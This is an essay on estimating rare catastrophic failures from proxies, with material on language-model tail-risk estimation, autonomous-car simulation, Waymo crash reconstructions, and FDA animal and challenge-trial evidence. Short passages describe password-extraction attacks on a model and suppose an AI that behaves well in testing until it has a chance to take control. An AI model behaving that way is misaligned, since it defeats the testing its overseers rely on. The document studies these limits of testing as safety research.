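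A few months earlier, Wu and Hilton (2024) had studied a simpler version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random text to small models that always gave their most likely next token (a word or part of a word), and tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would come out. They ran each model about 4 billion times on each type of text to find the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was allowed only about 65,000 runs.

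The best methods used importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare event is more common, and then corrects for the alteration. An input made 1,000 times more likely, for example, counts a thousandth as much. Another approach fitted a distribution to the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and extrapolated from those. This was less accurate, but it can work without any examples of the rare event, which importance sampling needs and which are sometimes impossible to find. Wu and Hilton mention a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it infeasible to find an input that gives a particular output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate.

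Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest events as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, eight steps that each have a one in ten chance make an event with a one in 100 million chance. This method had less overall bias than the earlier activation method, which tended to overestimate, but its errors varied more from token to token. When they scored underestimates much more harshly than overestimates, the earlier method did better. Which method is better therefore depends partly on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise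 a false alarm.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to whole answers. They adjust a model's activations to make it more likely to give harmful answers, sample from this altered version, and correct the results to estimate the original model's elicitation probabilities. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once when each query was tried 10,000 times.

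Rewording a query, with no attempt to get round the safeguards, could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. An evaluation that uses one wording per request can therefore miss much of the tail. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst risk among unseen queries quite accurately, but the test was easy because they randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 queries into a test set and a deployment set, so versions of the same query could appear in both.

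### When the disaster has a separate cause

All these extrapolations assume that the same mechanism produces the disaster and the milder events in the sample. A car that tends to brake late will probably have many near misses before it crashes. But a car that mistakes a construction worker's portable stop sign for an ordinary one may stop normally and then drive on into danger, and engineers could not predict this from its record of late braking. Åsljung recommends measures that register a threat from every cause of failure, which requires engineers to know the causes.

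A forecast can miss a second mechanism. Suppose that one in 20,000 of the invented queries above is of a different kind, with an elicitation probability of 90%. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case the ten highest scores would be the same as before, and so would the forecast of 0.7% for the worst of 100,000 queries. But 100,000 queries would contain five of the rare kind on average, and almost certainly at least one, so the true figure would be about 90%, even if the line fit the test data perfectly. The developer would need to test about 60,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the rare kind.

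Schwarzer and Niekum created this failure in a game where a language model must keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract it, but 0.32% were much stronger attacks that a search algorithm had tailored to the model. On average, a test set of 44 prompts contained 0.14 of these attacks, and a deployment set of 891 contained nearly three. Forecasts from the test sets were usually too low.

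They also found underestimates on real conversations. Using user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The straight-line forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. These prompts were not built to contain two populations, so a tail that bends upward could also explain the result.

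One proposed remedy is to train the model until its tail becomes easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60. But the training data included the strong attacks, so the result does not show that the method would work for dangers that developers cannot produce.

An AI system that behaved well until it had a real opportunity to take control would be an extreme case of this problem. Its elicitation probabilities on ordinary queries might be tiny, and their tail perfectly straight, but they would describe only occasional lapses when it had nothing to gain. Developers could not safely include real opportunities to take control in their sample, the way Schwarzer and Niekum could include password attacks.

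A high forecast is therefore more informative than a low one. If the lapses seen in testing are enough to make serious harm likely after release, the developer has good reason to delay, whether or not the system has hidden aims. A low forecast covers only the kinds of failure that the test could detect.

Wu and Hilton suggest a way to check whether a model behaves well only during training. Developers would define a range of inputs wide enough to give every possible deployment situation some probability, however small, and estimate the chance of a catastrophic action across that range. In principle, the estimate would then include the rare opportunities. But someone would have to specify such a range, and the estimation method would have to work even if no search could find an input that triggered the behaviour. Wu and Hilton tested their methods on single tokens from models with at most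 four layers, whereas a real attempt to take control would probably involve a long series of actions.

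## Simulated and staged dangers in driving and medicine

Engineers can also imitate the danger on a computer or a closed track. A simulated child can run in front of a simulated car a million times without anyone getting hurt. Developers use these imitations either to find failures so that they can fix them, or to estimate how often failures will happen in use. The two purposes need different methods. A search that turns up 50 crashes does not give a crash rate, because the testers deliberately looked for dangerous situations.

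### Searching for likely failures

Ordinary simulation finds rare failures slowly because almost every run is uneventful. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use a search algorithm to find them instead. The algorithm controls everything in the simulated surroundings that would normally be random, such as the wind, sensor errors and the movements of other road users. It does not control the system under test and needs no information about how that system works. It improves through reinforcement learning, using the score from each run to adjust its next attempt.

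A run that ends without a failure gets a large penalty. Each step also gets a smaller penalty, which is larger for less likely disturbances. If the step penalty is the negative logarithm of the disturbance's probability, the step penalties add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the best-scoring run is the most likely route to a failure. Likelihood matters because some failure is almost always possible. For instance, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, but engineers learn little from a simulation that shows this.

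Lee's team used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other, and searched for likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft. A second version of the method runs a new system and an old one side by side and looks for encounters in which only the new one fails. Developers could use this to check a software update. The search cannot prove that no failures remain. Mathematical verification sometimes can, but it is hard to apply to large systems, which engineers often have to simplify first.

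In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. The algorithm controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and found a crash in each of the three set-ups. One crash exposed a flaw in the driving program, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road and so had very little time to react to someone walking in from the kerb. Koren and colleagues suggested extending the car's sensing range beyond the kerb. They had deliberately used a simple driving program, so the result supports the search method but has no bearing on the safety of commercial cars.

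### Crashes that no car could avoid

In the other two set-ups the pedestrian was to blame, so the crash gave engineers nothing to fix. Automated searches often produce crashes like this. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples. Researchers examined 192 crashes produced by a tool called AV-Fuzzer and attributed 151 to the other vehicles. Another method placed vehicles at random and drove them at constant speed, and the other vehicles were at fault in all 1,109 of its crashes. Searches can also find essentially the same crash repeatedly. A tool called DoppelTest produced 52 crashes, but only four were distinct.

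Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the scoring to deal with both problems. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The rules set a minimum safe distance and specify how a driver must respond when the distance becomes too short. A crash received the full score only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set share of the run. The original search had mostly found crashes in which the car was not at fault. With the new scoring, the car broke the rules in every crash found, and in most crashes it broke them for more than a quarter of the run. They also added a bonus for crashes that differed from those already found.

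Li and colleagues propose looking for the hardest situation a car could still survive. The tester starts with an easy case and makes it harder, for example by bringing another vehicle closer or speeding it up, until one more change would leave no safe response. In simple cases, such as merging onto a road where the other vehicle has priority, the tester can calculate this limit.

A test can also be too easy. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed and would collide only if both were within five metres of the merge point at once. If one starts more than ten metres further away than the other, they will miss each other even if the tested car's software ignores the other vehicle. Li and colleagues therefore count a pass only when the car would have crashed without changing its speed. Testing only the hardest survivable case assumes that a car that passes it will also pass easier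 ones. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems and found that most were not this consistent.

These repairs create a new problem for cases like the Santa Monica crash. Li and colleagues assume that other road users obey the traffic rules, which a child running out from behind a double-parked SUV may not do. Under the rules that Corso and colleagues used, a car can be at fault only for what it does once a collision is imminent. A car that drove past a school too fast and then braked perfectly could pass both tests. A crash that no car could avoid in the final second may have been avoidable ten seconds earlier, so engineers should be careful about discarding crashes because the car was not to blame.

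### Estimating how often failures happen

To estimate a crash rate, the tester has to account for how often the simulated situations arise in use. The simplest way is to simulate ordinary trips and count the crashes. If the crash probability per trip is p and the tester runs n trips, the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of crashes. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes, which takes about 100 million trips if one trip in a million ends in a crash.

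Importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton used on language models, needs far fewer. The tester makes dangerous events more common and then gives each crash a weight that corrects for this:

w = P(x)/q(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of the trip in ordinary traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation. Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in one of every 100 such cases, which gives the same crash rate of one in a million. If the tester makes a pedestrian step out on half of all simulated trips, one trip in 200 ends in a crash, and each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 trips there will be about 100 crashes, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million. The typical error is again 10%, but the tester needs 5,000 times fewer trips.

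The reduction in trips applies only to dangers that the tester thought to make more common. Suppose the car also crashes on one trip in a million for a reason unrelated to pedestrians, so the true rate is two in a million. The 20,000 trips would have about a 2% chance of including such a crash. The tester would almost always report about half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%.

Long scenes are also difficult because a trip's weight is the product of the weights of all the altered choices in it. If the simulator doubles the chance of a manoeuvre from 10% to 20% at every step, the average squared weight grows by about 6% per step and more than 400-fold over 100 steps, so a handful of trips can dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, note that this variation in weights can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex scenes,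 and that many methods work only for short scenes with few road users.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues found a way to handle longer scenes. Almost all the simulated traffic behaves naturally, but a neural network learns when to make one vehicle do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Most moments in traffic contain no useful information about crashes, so the researchers trained the network only on the critical ones, discarding more than 99% of the simulated steps.

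They then compared how many tests were needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in altered traffic | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
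| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

For the short highway, Feng and colleagues checked the method against about 234 million ordinary simulated tests. After weighting, the crash rate and the mix of crash types and severities matched those in the ordinary tests. Crashes were about 20,000 times more common in the altered traffic, but the number of tests needed fell only about 2,100-fold because the crashes had unequal weights.

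On the tracks, a real Lincoln car running open-source driving software shared the road with virtual vehicles. Nobody could have driven 25 million ordinary tests there, so no similar check was possible. A rare kind of crash that the network had not learned to provoke would probably not appear in 156 tests.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the estimates from the ordinary simulated traffic. If that traffic model is wrong, the accelerated tests will be wrong too. The tests varied only vehicle movements and road layout, so the acceleration is impressive for dangers caused by other drivers but does not extend to fog, unusual objects or a child hidden behind a parked car.

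### When to stop testing scenarios

Many developers test a list of difficult scenarios without weighting them. Zhao and colleagues point out that this practice has no stopping rule. Completing the list does not show how much risk remains, because the list has no known connection to how often each situation occurs on the road. Finding many faults does not show this either. In a study of large IBM software systems, more than 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of these might improve safety less than fixing one common fault.

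Their remedy resembles Popov's separate rates for different driving conditions. The developer estimates the failure probability θᵢ for each type of scenario and weights it by the type's share of real driving, Opᵢ:

θ = θ₁Op₁ + θ₂Op₂ + … + θₙOpₙ

The developer can then stop when θ is low enough, provided that the shares are right and the list is complete, both of which are difficult to establish.

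This approach also shows when testing from a list of scenarios finds faults faster than ordinary driving. In a hypothetical example, a developer can run 1,000 tests and has ten types of scenario. One fault appears only in a type that makes up 0.1% of driving, where it causes a failure one time in 20. Another appears in a type that makes up 90% of driving, where it causes a failure one time in 200.

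| Fault | Chance of missing it with 100 tests of each type | Chance of missing it with 1,000 tests drawn from ordinary driving | Failures per million scenarios in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rare type | 0.6% | 95% | 50 |
| In the common type | 61% | 1% | 4,500 |

The list would almost certainly find the rare fault but would probably miss the one that causes 90 times as many failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better.

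### Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes

Researchers can connect scenarios to real frequencies by using every serious crash from a particular place. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) did this for Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran its taxi service, in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*. They started with all fatal crashes recorded there from 2008 to 2017 and reconstructed the 72 that involved a passenger vehicle and had enough information. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations.

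In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the crash, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond, preventing 82% of the crashes and making another 10% less severe. The remaining 8% were unchanged, and in all of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

Software that obeys speed limits and traffic lights will not start many of the crashes that reckless drivers start, which makes the perfect result for the first group less surprising. The second result is more informative, but Scanlon and colleagues ran each case only once and did not model the uncertainty in reconstructions made from police reports. A small change in another car's position or speed might turn a near miss into a collision. The sample also consists entirely of crashes that humans had, so it cannot include new kinds of crash that only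 automated cars would cause. The researchers therefore caution against treating the results as a full estimate of safety.

Many of the original drivers were impaired, so beating them is a low standard. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) compared the software with a model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. The model's reaction time depends on how the situation develops, and Waymo fitted it to data from human drivers. The comparison used the 16 reconstructed conflicts in which Waymo's car had to brake or steer urgently.

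| Outcome in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | Model of an attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Serious-injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions in 16 cases is too small to show a general advantage, although the software also reduced injury risk more than the model did in every case. The model is a demanding standard in that it is always attentive, which no human is. But it begins each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison measures reactions to an emergency and not whether a careful person would have avoided it.

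After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo used a model of this kind and said that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, while its car did so at under 6 mph. If the model again started from the car's speed of 17 mph, the estimate does not show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

Waymo also uses the model as a pass mark in a much larger set of simulated emergencies. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* reports that the set contains thousands of scenarios drawn from crash records, everyday driving data and Waymo's own road tests. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company can raise the pass mark by shortening the model's response time, and it sets different pass marks for conflicts with vehicles and conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists.

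### Dummies on a test track

A track test uses a real car, brakes and sensors, which removes many of the doubts about simulation. In a test used by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, a child-sized dummy on a moving platform emerges from behind parked cars at 5 km/h. The car must detect the dummy and brake without help from the driver. The test closely resembles the Santa Monica crash, with a dummy in place of the child.

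Cars with automatic pedestrian braking are now common enough for researchers to compare test results with real crashes. In 2022, IIHS reported that cars with the technology had a pedestrian crash rate about 27% lower than cars without it, but it found no difference on dark roads without street lighting. IIHS had been rating these systems in daylight, and a good rating evidently did not predict performance on unlit roads. It introduced a night test the same year.

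Clothing can also affect detection. In 2025, IIHS tested three cars at night with a dummy wearing reflective strips like those on roadworkers' jackets. Two of the cars had trouble detecting the dummy, even though the strips make people easier for human drivers to see. Few engineers would have listed reflective clothing as a hazard, and a test using a dummy without the strips would not have revealed the problem.

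### Generated driving worlds

Older driving simulators replay recorded roads or use scenes that engineers build by hand. Since 2025, companies have increasingly used generative world models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of video and produce new scenes that change as the simulated car moves. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, introduced GAIA-2 in March 2025. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo's model generates camera images and lidar data (laser distance measurements), and the company's examples included a tornado and an elephant in the road.

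A simulated scene that looks convincing to a person can still be a poor test, because the car's software may react to details that people overlook, as the reflective strips showed. A better check is to recreate a recorded drive in simulation and compare how the same software responds to the recording and the simulation. This works for ordinary scenes, but Waymo has few recordings of elephants. The network has learned from videos of elephants, so the generated elephant may have the right shape, but its laser reflections may be little more than a guess.

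Researchers can also check whether a simulator produces dangerous events at the right rate. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a model of human traffic at one roundabout. The real crash rate there was 1.21 per 10,000 km and the simulated rate was 1.25. The model also reproduced the types and severities of crashes in five years of police reports. This is strong evidence for that roundabout, but the comparison was possible only because enough crashes had already happened there.

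Zhao and colleagues suggest a formal version of this check. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points. They get only 83%, so the simulator fails. After improvements, the simulator produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and just passes.

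The check is less useful for rare disasters. If neither the road sample nor the simulation contains a crash, their crash rates will match even if the simulator is poor. The rates can also match when the car fails in different situations on the road and in simulation. Zhao and colleagues also note that simulating a crash that could never happen wastes some engineering time, whereas missing a real danger could kill someone.

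Generated worlds are currently more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen. If a car drives into a generated elephant, engineers can investigate and perhaps repeat the test with a large dummy. If the car stops safely, they learn much less, because they do not know whether a real elephant would look the same to its sensors.

### The diabetes simulator

In January 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova in place of animal trials for some insulin treatments, including the programs that control an artificial pancreas. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, and an artificial pancreas measures their blood sugar and adjusts the dose automatically. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar to a fatal level, so a faulty control program could kill its user. Researchers used to test these programs on animals before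 trying them on people.

The simulator contains 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each one is a set of equations for how the body absorbs sugar and responds to insulin. The values in the equations differ from patient to patient, which covers more variation between people than an animal trial could. The simulator also imitates errors in the blood-sugar sensor and delays in the insulin's effect. Researchers can give all 300 patients a large meal or a mistaken dose and see whose blood sugar falls too low.

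The developers based the equations partly on detailed measurements from about 200 people without diabetes who had eaten a test meal. The first version was weakest at simulating low blood sugar, the greatest danger. It left out glucagon, a hormone the body releases to raise low blood sugar, and did not fully capture how insulin acts at low sugar levels. The developers added both in 2013. A controller could therefore have done well in the original simulator without being tested on realistic episodes of low blood sugar.

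The FDA could accept this imperfection because the simulator replaced only the animal stage. It was followed by a small human trial in which medical staff monitored the patients and could give them sugar if necessary. Doctors would probably discover a mistake in the simulator while they could still correct it.

In November 2023, the FDA published general guidance on computer models used as evidence for medical devices. A company must first state the question the model will help answer. It then assesses the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much weight the model has compared with other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the stronger the supporting evidence should be. That evidence can include checks that the software solves its equations correctly and comparisons with laboratory, animal or patient data. The company should also explain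 why those comparisons are relevant to the situation where it wants to use the model, which means defending line 2 of the argument from a proxy. The guidance covers models based on physics or biology and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, which have no such equations to check.

### Simulated patients in crisis

Researchers cannot ethically have a suicidal person talk to an untested chatbot to see whether it does harm. Medical schools have long used actors as patients, and developers now use language models in a similar way. In VERA-MH, a test that the mental-health company Spring Health introduced in 2025, one model plays a person with a given background and level of suicide risk and talks with the chatbot being tested. Another model grades the conversation using criteria written by clinicians, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and directed the person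 to human help.

This is a better test than a single alarming question, because the simulated patient can reveal the danger gradually or reject the first offer of help. Researchers can also repeat it thousands of times. Clinicians can check the grading by scoring the same conversations, but checking whether the simulated patients behave like real people in crisis is much harder. A language model playing the patient may describe feelings more clearly than a desperate person would, or accept advice more readily. The conversations may also be too short to reveal some failures. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

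In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Developers could use figures like this to weight their simulated cases, as Zhao and colleagues propose for driving. But a good grade shows only that the chatbot's replies met the clinicians' criteria. The simulation does not include what a person does after the conversation ends, so it cannot show whether the replies would keep a real person alive.

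## Animals, volunteers and indirect measures in medicine

Regulators have to decide whether to approve an anthrax treatment before anyone knows if it will save patients. The FDA's Animal Rule, a 2002 regulation, sets out how the agency makes such decisions. It is unusually explicit about line 2 of the argument from a proxy, the premise that links the test situation to the target situation.

### The Animal Rule

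In the 1980s the US Army found that pyridostigmine, a drug for muscle weakness, protected animals against the nerve agent soman. Aebersold (2011), in *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*, recounts that the FDA told the Army in 1988 it had no way to approve a drug on animal evidence. Soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War took pyridostigmine under orders as an experimental drug, after the FDA waived the requirement for informed consent. The FDA published the Animal Rule in 2002.

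The rule covers only treatments for serious conditions caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances that can kill or permanently disable. It applies when deliberately exposing volunteers would be unethical, trials after an accident or attack have not been feasible, and no other route to approval is open. The FDA then accepts animal evidence that a drug works if it meets four conditions:

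1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the drug prevents it.
2. The drug works in more than one species expected to respond as humans would, unless a single species is a well-established model.
3. The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit wanted in people, which usually means survival or the prevention of major illness.
4. Data from animals and people make it possible to choose an effective human dose.

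The company must still test the drug's safety in people. It must also plan to study patients if an emergency makes this feasible, as researchers later did with tecovirimat, a smallpox drug. Patients must receive a leaflet stating that the evidence of benefit comes only from animals.

Without a human trial of a drug's benefit, the FDA wants to know how the drug works, as a reason to believe that the animal results apply to people. It does not normally ask this, because a human trial measures the benefit directly. In its explanation of the rule, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Animal Models for Assessing Countermeasures to Bioterrorism Agents* (2011), the agency points out that doctors were using quinine and the smallpox vaccine before they accepted that germs cause disease.

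One commenter on the draft rule argued that repeated studies in a single species should be enough. The FDA replied that repetition makes the animal finding more credible but does not show that it is relevant to humans. Testing in a second species is meant to strengthen the evidence for that relevance.

Pyridostigmine, the first drug approved under the rule, in 2003, shows how the two requirements work together. It gave monkeys and guinea pigs substantial protection against soman but did much less for rats and rabbits. Researchers traced the difference to an enzyme that binds soman and already protects some species, rodents in particular. Human levels of the enzyme suggested that people would respond more like monkeys and guinea pigs. If the Army had tested only one group of species, it might have missed the difference, and it needed to know the mechanism to tell which animals better predicted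 the human response.

Safety tests in other fields often lack both. IIHS's early ratings of automatic braking used a dummy in daylight, with no published account of what the sensors needed to recognise a person. Such an account would have raised the question of darkness, and a second, differently dressed dummy might have exposed the problem with reflective strips. A chatbot test that uses one language model to play every suicidal patient has a similar weakness, because a quirk of that model could affect all the results.

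The FDA sometimes accepts animal studies as the main evidence that a drug works. In 2006 it approved Cyanokit, a cyanide antidote, based mainly on one placebo-controlled study in dogs. French doctors had already given the drug to people who had inhaled smoke, and many survived, but the FDA would not treat this as proof without a comparison group. The FDA now lists 17 drugs, vaccines and antitoxins approved under this policy, known as the Animal Rule, up from two in the rule's first nine years.

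### Raxibacumab, from rabbits to a human dose

Anthrax toxins enter cells with the help of a protein called protective antigen. Raxibacumab binds to this protein and blocks the toxins' entry. To test whether this saves lives, researchers exposed rabbits and monkeys to about 200 times the dose of spores that kills half of the animals exposed to it. They began treatment when a test found protective antigen in the blood or, in rabbits, when a fever developed. This was on average 28 hours after exposure in rabbits and 42 hours in monkeys. The drug's 2012 label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, reports how many animals survived.

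| Treatment | Monkeys, 28 days | Rabbits, 14 days | Rabbits, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0 of 12 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 24 |
| Raxibacumab, 20 mg/kg | 7 of 14 (50%) | 5 of 18 (28%) | Not tested |
| Raxibacumab, 40 mg/kg | 9 of 14 (64%) | 8 of 18 (44%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Every animal on placebo died, so even these small studies clearly showed that raxibacumab works in both species. But doctors would also give a patient antibiotics. Antibiotics alone saved 95% to 100% of animals when treatment began this early, so adding raxibacumab could raise their survival very little.

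In October 2009, the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 7, with one abstention, that the animal results predicted a response in people. They also voted 17 to 6 to ask for evidence that raxibacumab adds to the benefit of antibiotics. A statistician on the committee calculated that distinguishing 95% survival from 85% would take about 400 animals.

The researchers instead made the rabbits' situation more like that of the 2001 patients, about half of whom had died despite antibiotics. They waited 84 hours before treating, by which time 58% of the rabbits were dead. Of the rest, 24 of 37 (65%) survived on an antibiotic alone and 32 of 39 (82%) on the antibiotic plus raxibacumab. If raxibacumab added nothing, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the result missed the usual 5% threshold. The advisers still voted overwhelmingly that the result showed a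 benefit, according to *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax*. The delay made the test more realistic in one respect, but it also limited the comparison to the hardier or less heavily infected rabbits.

Later evidence supports the advisers' judgement. *A Review of the Efficacy of FDA-Approved B. anthracis Anti-Toxin Agents* (Couse, Cui and colleagues, 2021) collected 23 animal experiments that added one of three similar antitoxins to antibiotics. Only one experiment was statistically significant by itself, but together they showed a 36% lower risk of death, with similar reductions in rabbits and monkeys. None of the animals received the fluids and blood-pressure drugs that a hospital would give a person in shock. These treatments could make an antitoxin unnecessary, and pooling the experiments cannot show whether they do, because every experiment left them out.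 The team had separately found that raxibacumab helped dogs that were receiving such care, but those dogs had been given purified toxin rather than infected.

Researchers then had to choose a human dose. In healthy volunteers given 40 mg/kg, raxibacumab reached an average peak of about 1,020 micrograms per millilitre of blood. Their overall exposure was similar to or greater than that of rabbits and monkeys given the same dose. *Bacillus anthracis Protective Antigen Kinetics* explains that the dose must also account for how much protective antigen builds up during the illness, since the antibody has to bind it. In the animal studies, the concentration of raxibacumab was at least as high as the highest level of protective antigen. The volunteers did not have anthrax, so the choice of dose relies on the assumption that sick people would not have much more of the protein than sick animals do.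 Choosing doses for children required further extrapolation.

The human safety tests also had limits. Before approval, 326 healthy volunteers received raxibacumab, and none had anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. By the rule of three, this put an upper bound of about 0.9% on the risk. Emergent BioSolutions' *Raxibacumab US Prescribing Information* (2022) reports that 2 of 286 volunteers (0.7%) in a later trial had anaphylaxis. The label has carried a prominent warning since 2021. If the true rate is 0.7%, there was about a 10% chance of seeing no cases among the first 326 volunteers. This risk is probably worth taking for someone with inhalational anthrax, but it is harder to justify for someone who may only have been exposed.

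Trials in healthy volunteers also cannot reveal a harm that occurs only during the disease. Among the animals that died, those given raxibacumab had more severe brain damage than those given placebo, although they did not die sooner. Surviving animals had no visible brain damage. The drug might worsen an infection that has reached the brain, or the difference might reflect which animals the drug failed to save. Follow-up work on this question and on delayed treatment added two years and more than $10 million to the drug's development.

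Timing remains a weak point in the comparison with people. Untreated rabbits usually died three to five days after exposure and monkeys after four to six, whereas the patients who died in 2001 did so after roughly 9 to 14 days. A patient might reach hospital at a stage of the illness that the animal studies did not reproduce, so the survival percentages are better evidence that the drug would save some people than of how many it would save, which they forecast poorly.

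### Infecting volunteers on purpose

For some diseases, researchers can run a human challenge trial, in which they deliberately infect volunteers, watch them closely and treat them before they become seriously ill. The researchers don't have to extrapolate from animals to people, but they do have to extrapolate from mild illness to severe illness.

Jin and colleagues at the University of Oxford used the method to test a typhoid vaccine in *Efficacy and immunogenicity of a Vi-tetanus toxoid conjugate vaccine* (2017). They gave healthy adults either the typhoid vaccine or a control vaccine. About a month later, the volunteers swallowed a drink containing roughly 10,000 typhoid bacteria. Doctors monitored them for two weeks and gave everyone antibiotics, either at diagnosis or at the end. Typhoid developed in 24 of 31 volunteers in the control group and 13 of 37 who had received the typhoid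 vaccine. The vaccine's efficacy was therefore

1 − (13/37) ÷ (24/31) ≈ 55%

This trial needed only about 70 people in these two groups because most unvaccinated volunteers became infected. In a city where one person in 1,000 catches typhoid each year, researchers would have to follow tens of thousands of people to see as many cases.

The 55% efficacy estimate used a definition of illness that included anyone with bacteria in the blood, even without a fever. When Jin and colleagues counted only people who had a persistent fever followed by a positive blood test, which is closer to how a clinic finds cases, efficacy rose to 87%. A later trial of about 20,000 children in Nepal found an efficacy of 82%. The challenge trial had correctly shown that the vaccine works, and the World Health Organization recommended it before the Nepal results were available. But the estimated size of the benefit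 depended on the definition of illness, and only the field trial could show which definition gave the better forecast.

Ethics committees allow challenge trials when doctors can reliably cure the infection or when severe illness is very unlikely, and when volunteers understand the risk. These conditions also limit what the trials can show. In the first COVID-19 challenge trial, British researchers exposed 36 people aged 18 to 29 to the virus. Of the 34 whose results they analysed, 18 became infected and none became seriously ill. The trial provided no direct evidence about older people, who were the most likely to die.

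No version of this test is acceptable for anthrax. When the FDA asked in 1997 whether it could ever be ethical to expose volunteers to toxic substances to test antidotes, one commenter suggested that developers who trusted their drugs should volunteer themselves. Aebersold reports that the US Department of Defense opposed such tests and added that sublethal doses would be uninformative. The second objection concerns external validity, because a dose low enough to be safe may cause a different illness from the one the drug must treat.

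### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Even a trial in the right patients may not measure the outcome that matters. Researchers often measure a substitute, called a surrogate endpoint, because the outcome itself is rare or slow to appear. In 1992, for example, the FDA began to allow approval of AIDS drugs based on measures such as white blood cell counts, so that patients would not have to wait years for survival data.

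The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known warning about surrogates. After a heart attack, many people have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have more of them are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. By the late 1980s, many doctors were prescribing these drugs because they believed fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths.

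The CAST investigators first gave the drugs to patients who had recently had a heart attack and kept only those whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on the drug or switch to placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already responded well by the surrogate measure. Echt and colleagues reported the results for 1,498 patients, followed for an average of ten months, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991).

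| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-rhythm disturbance | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problem | 17 | 5 |
| Cause unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
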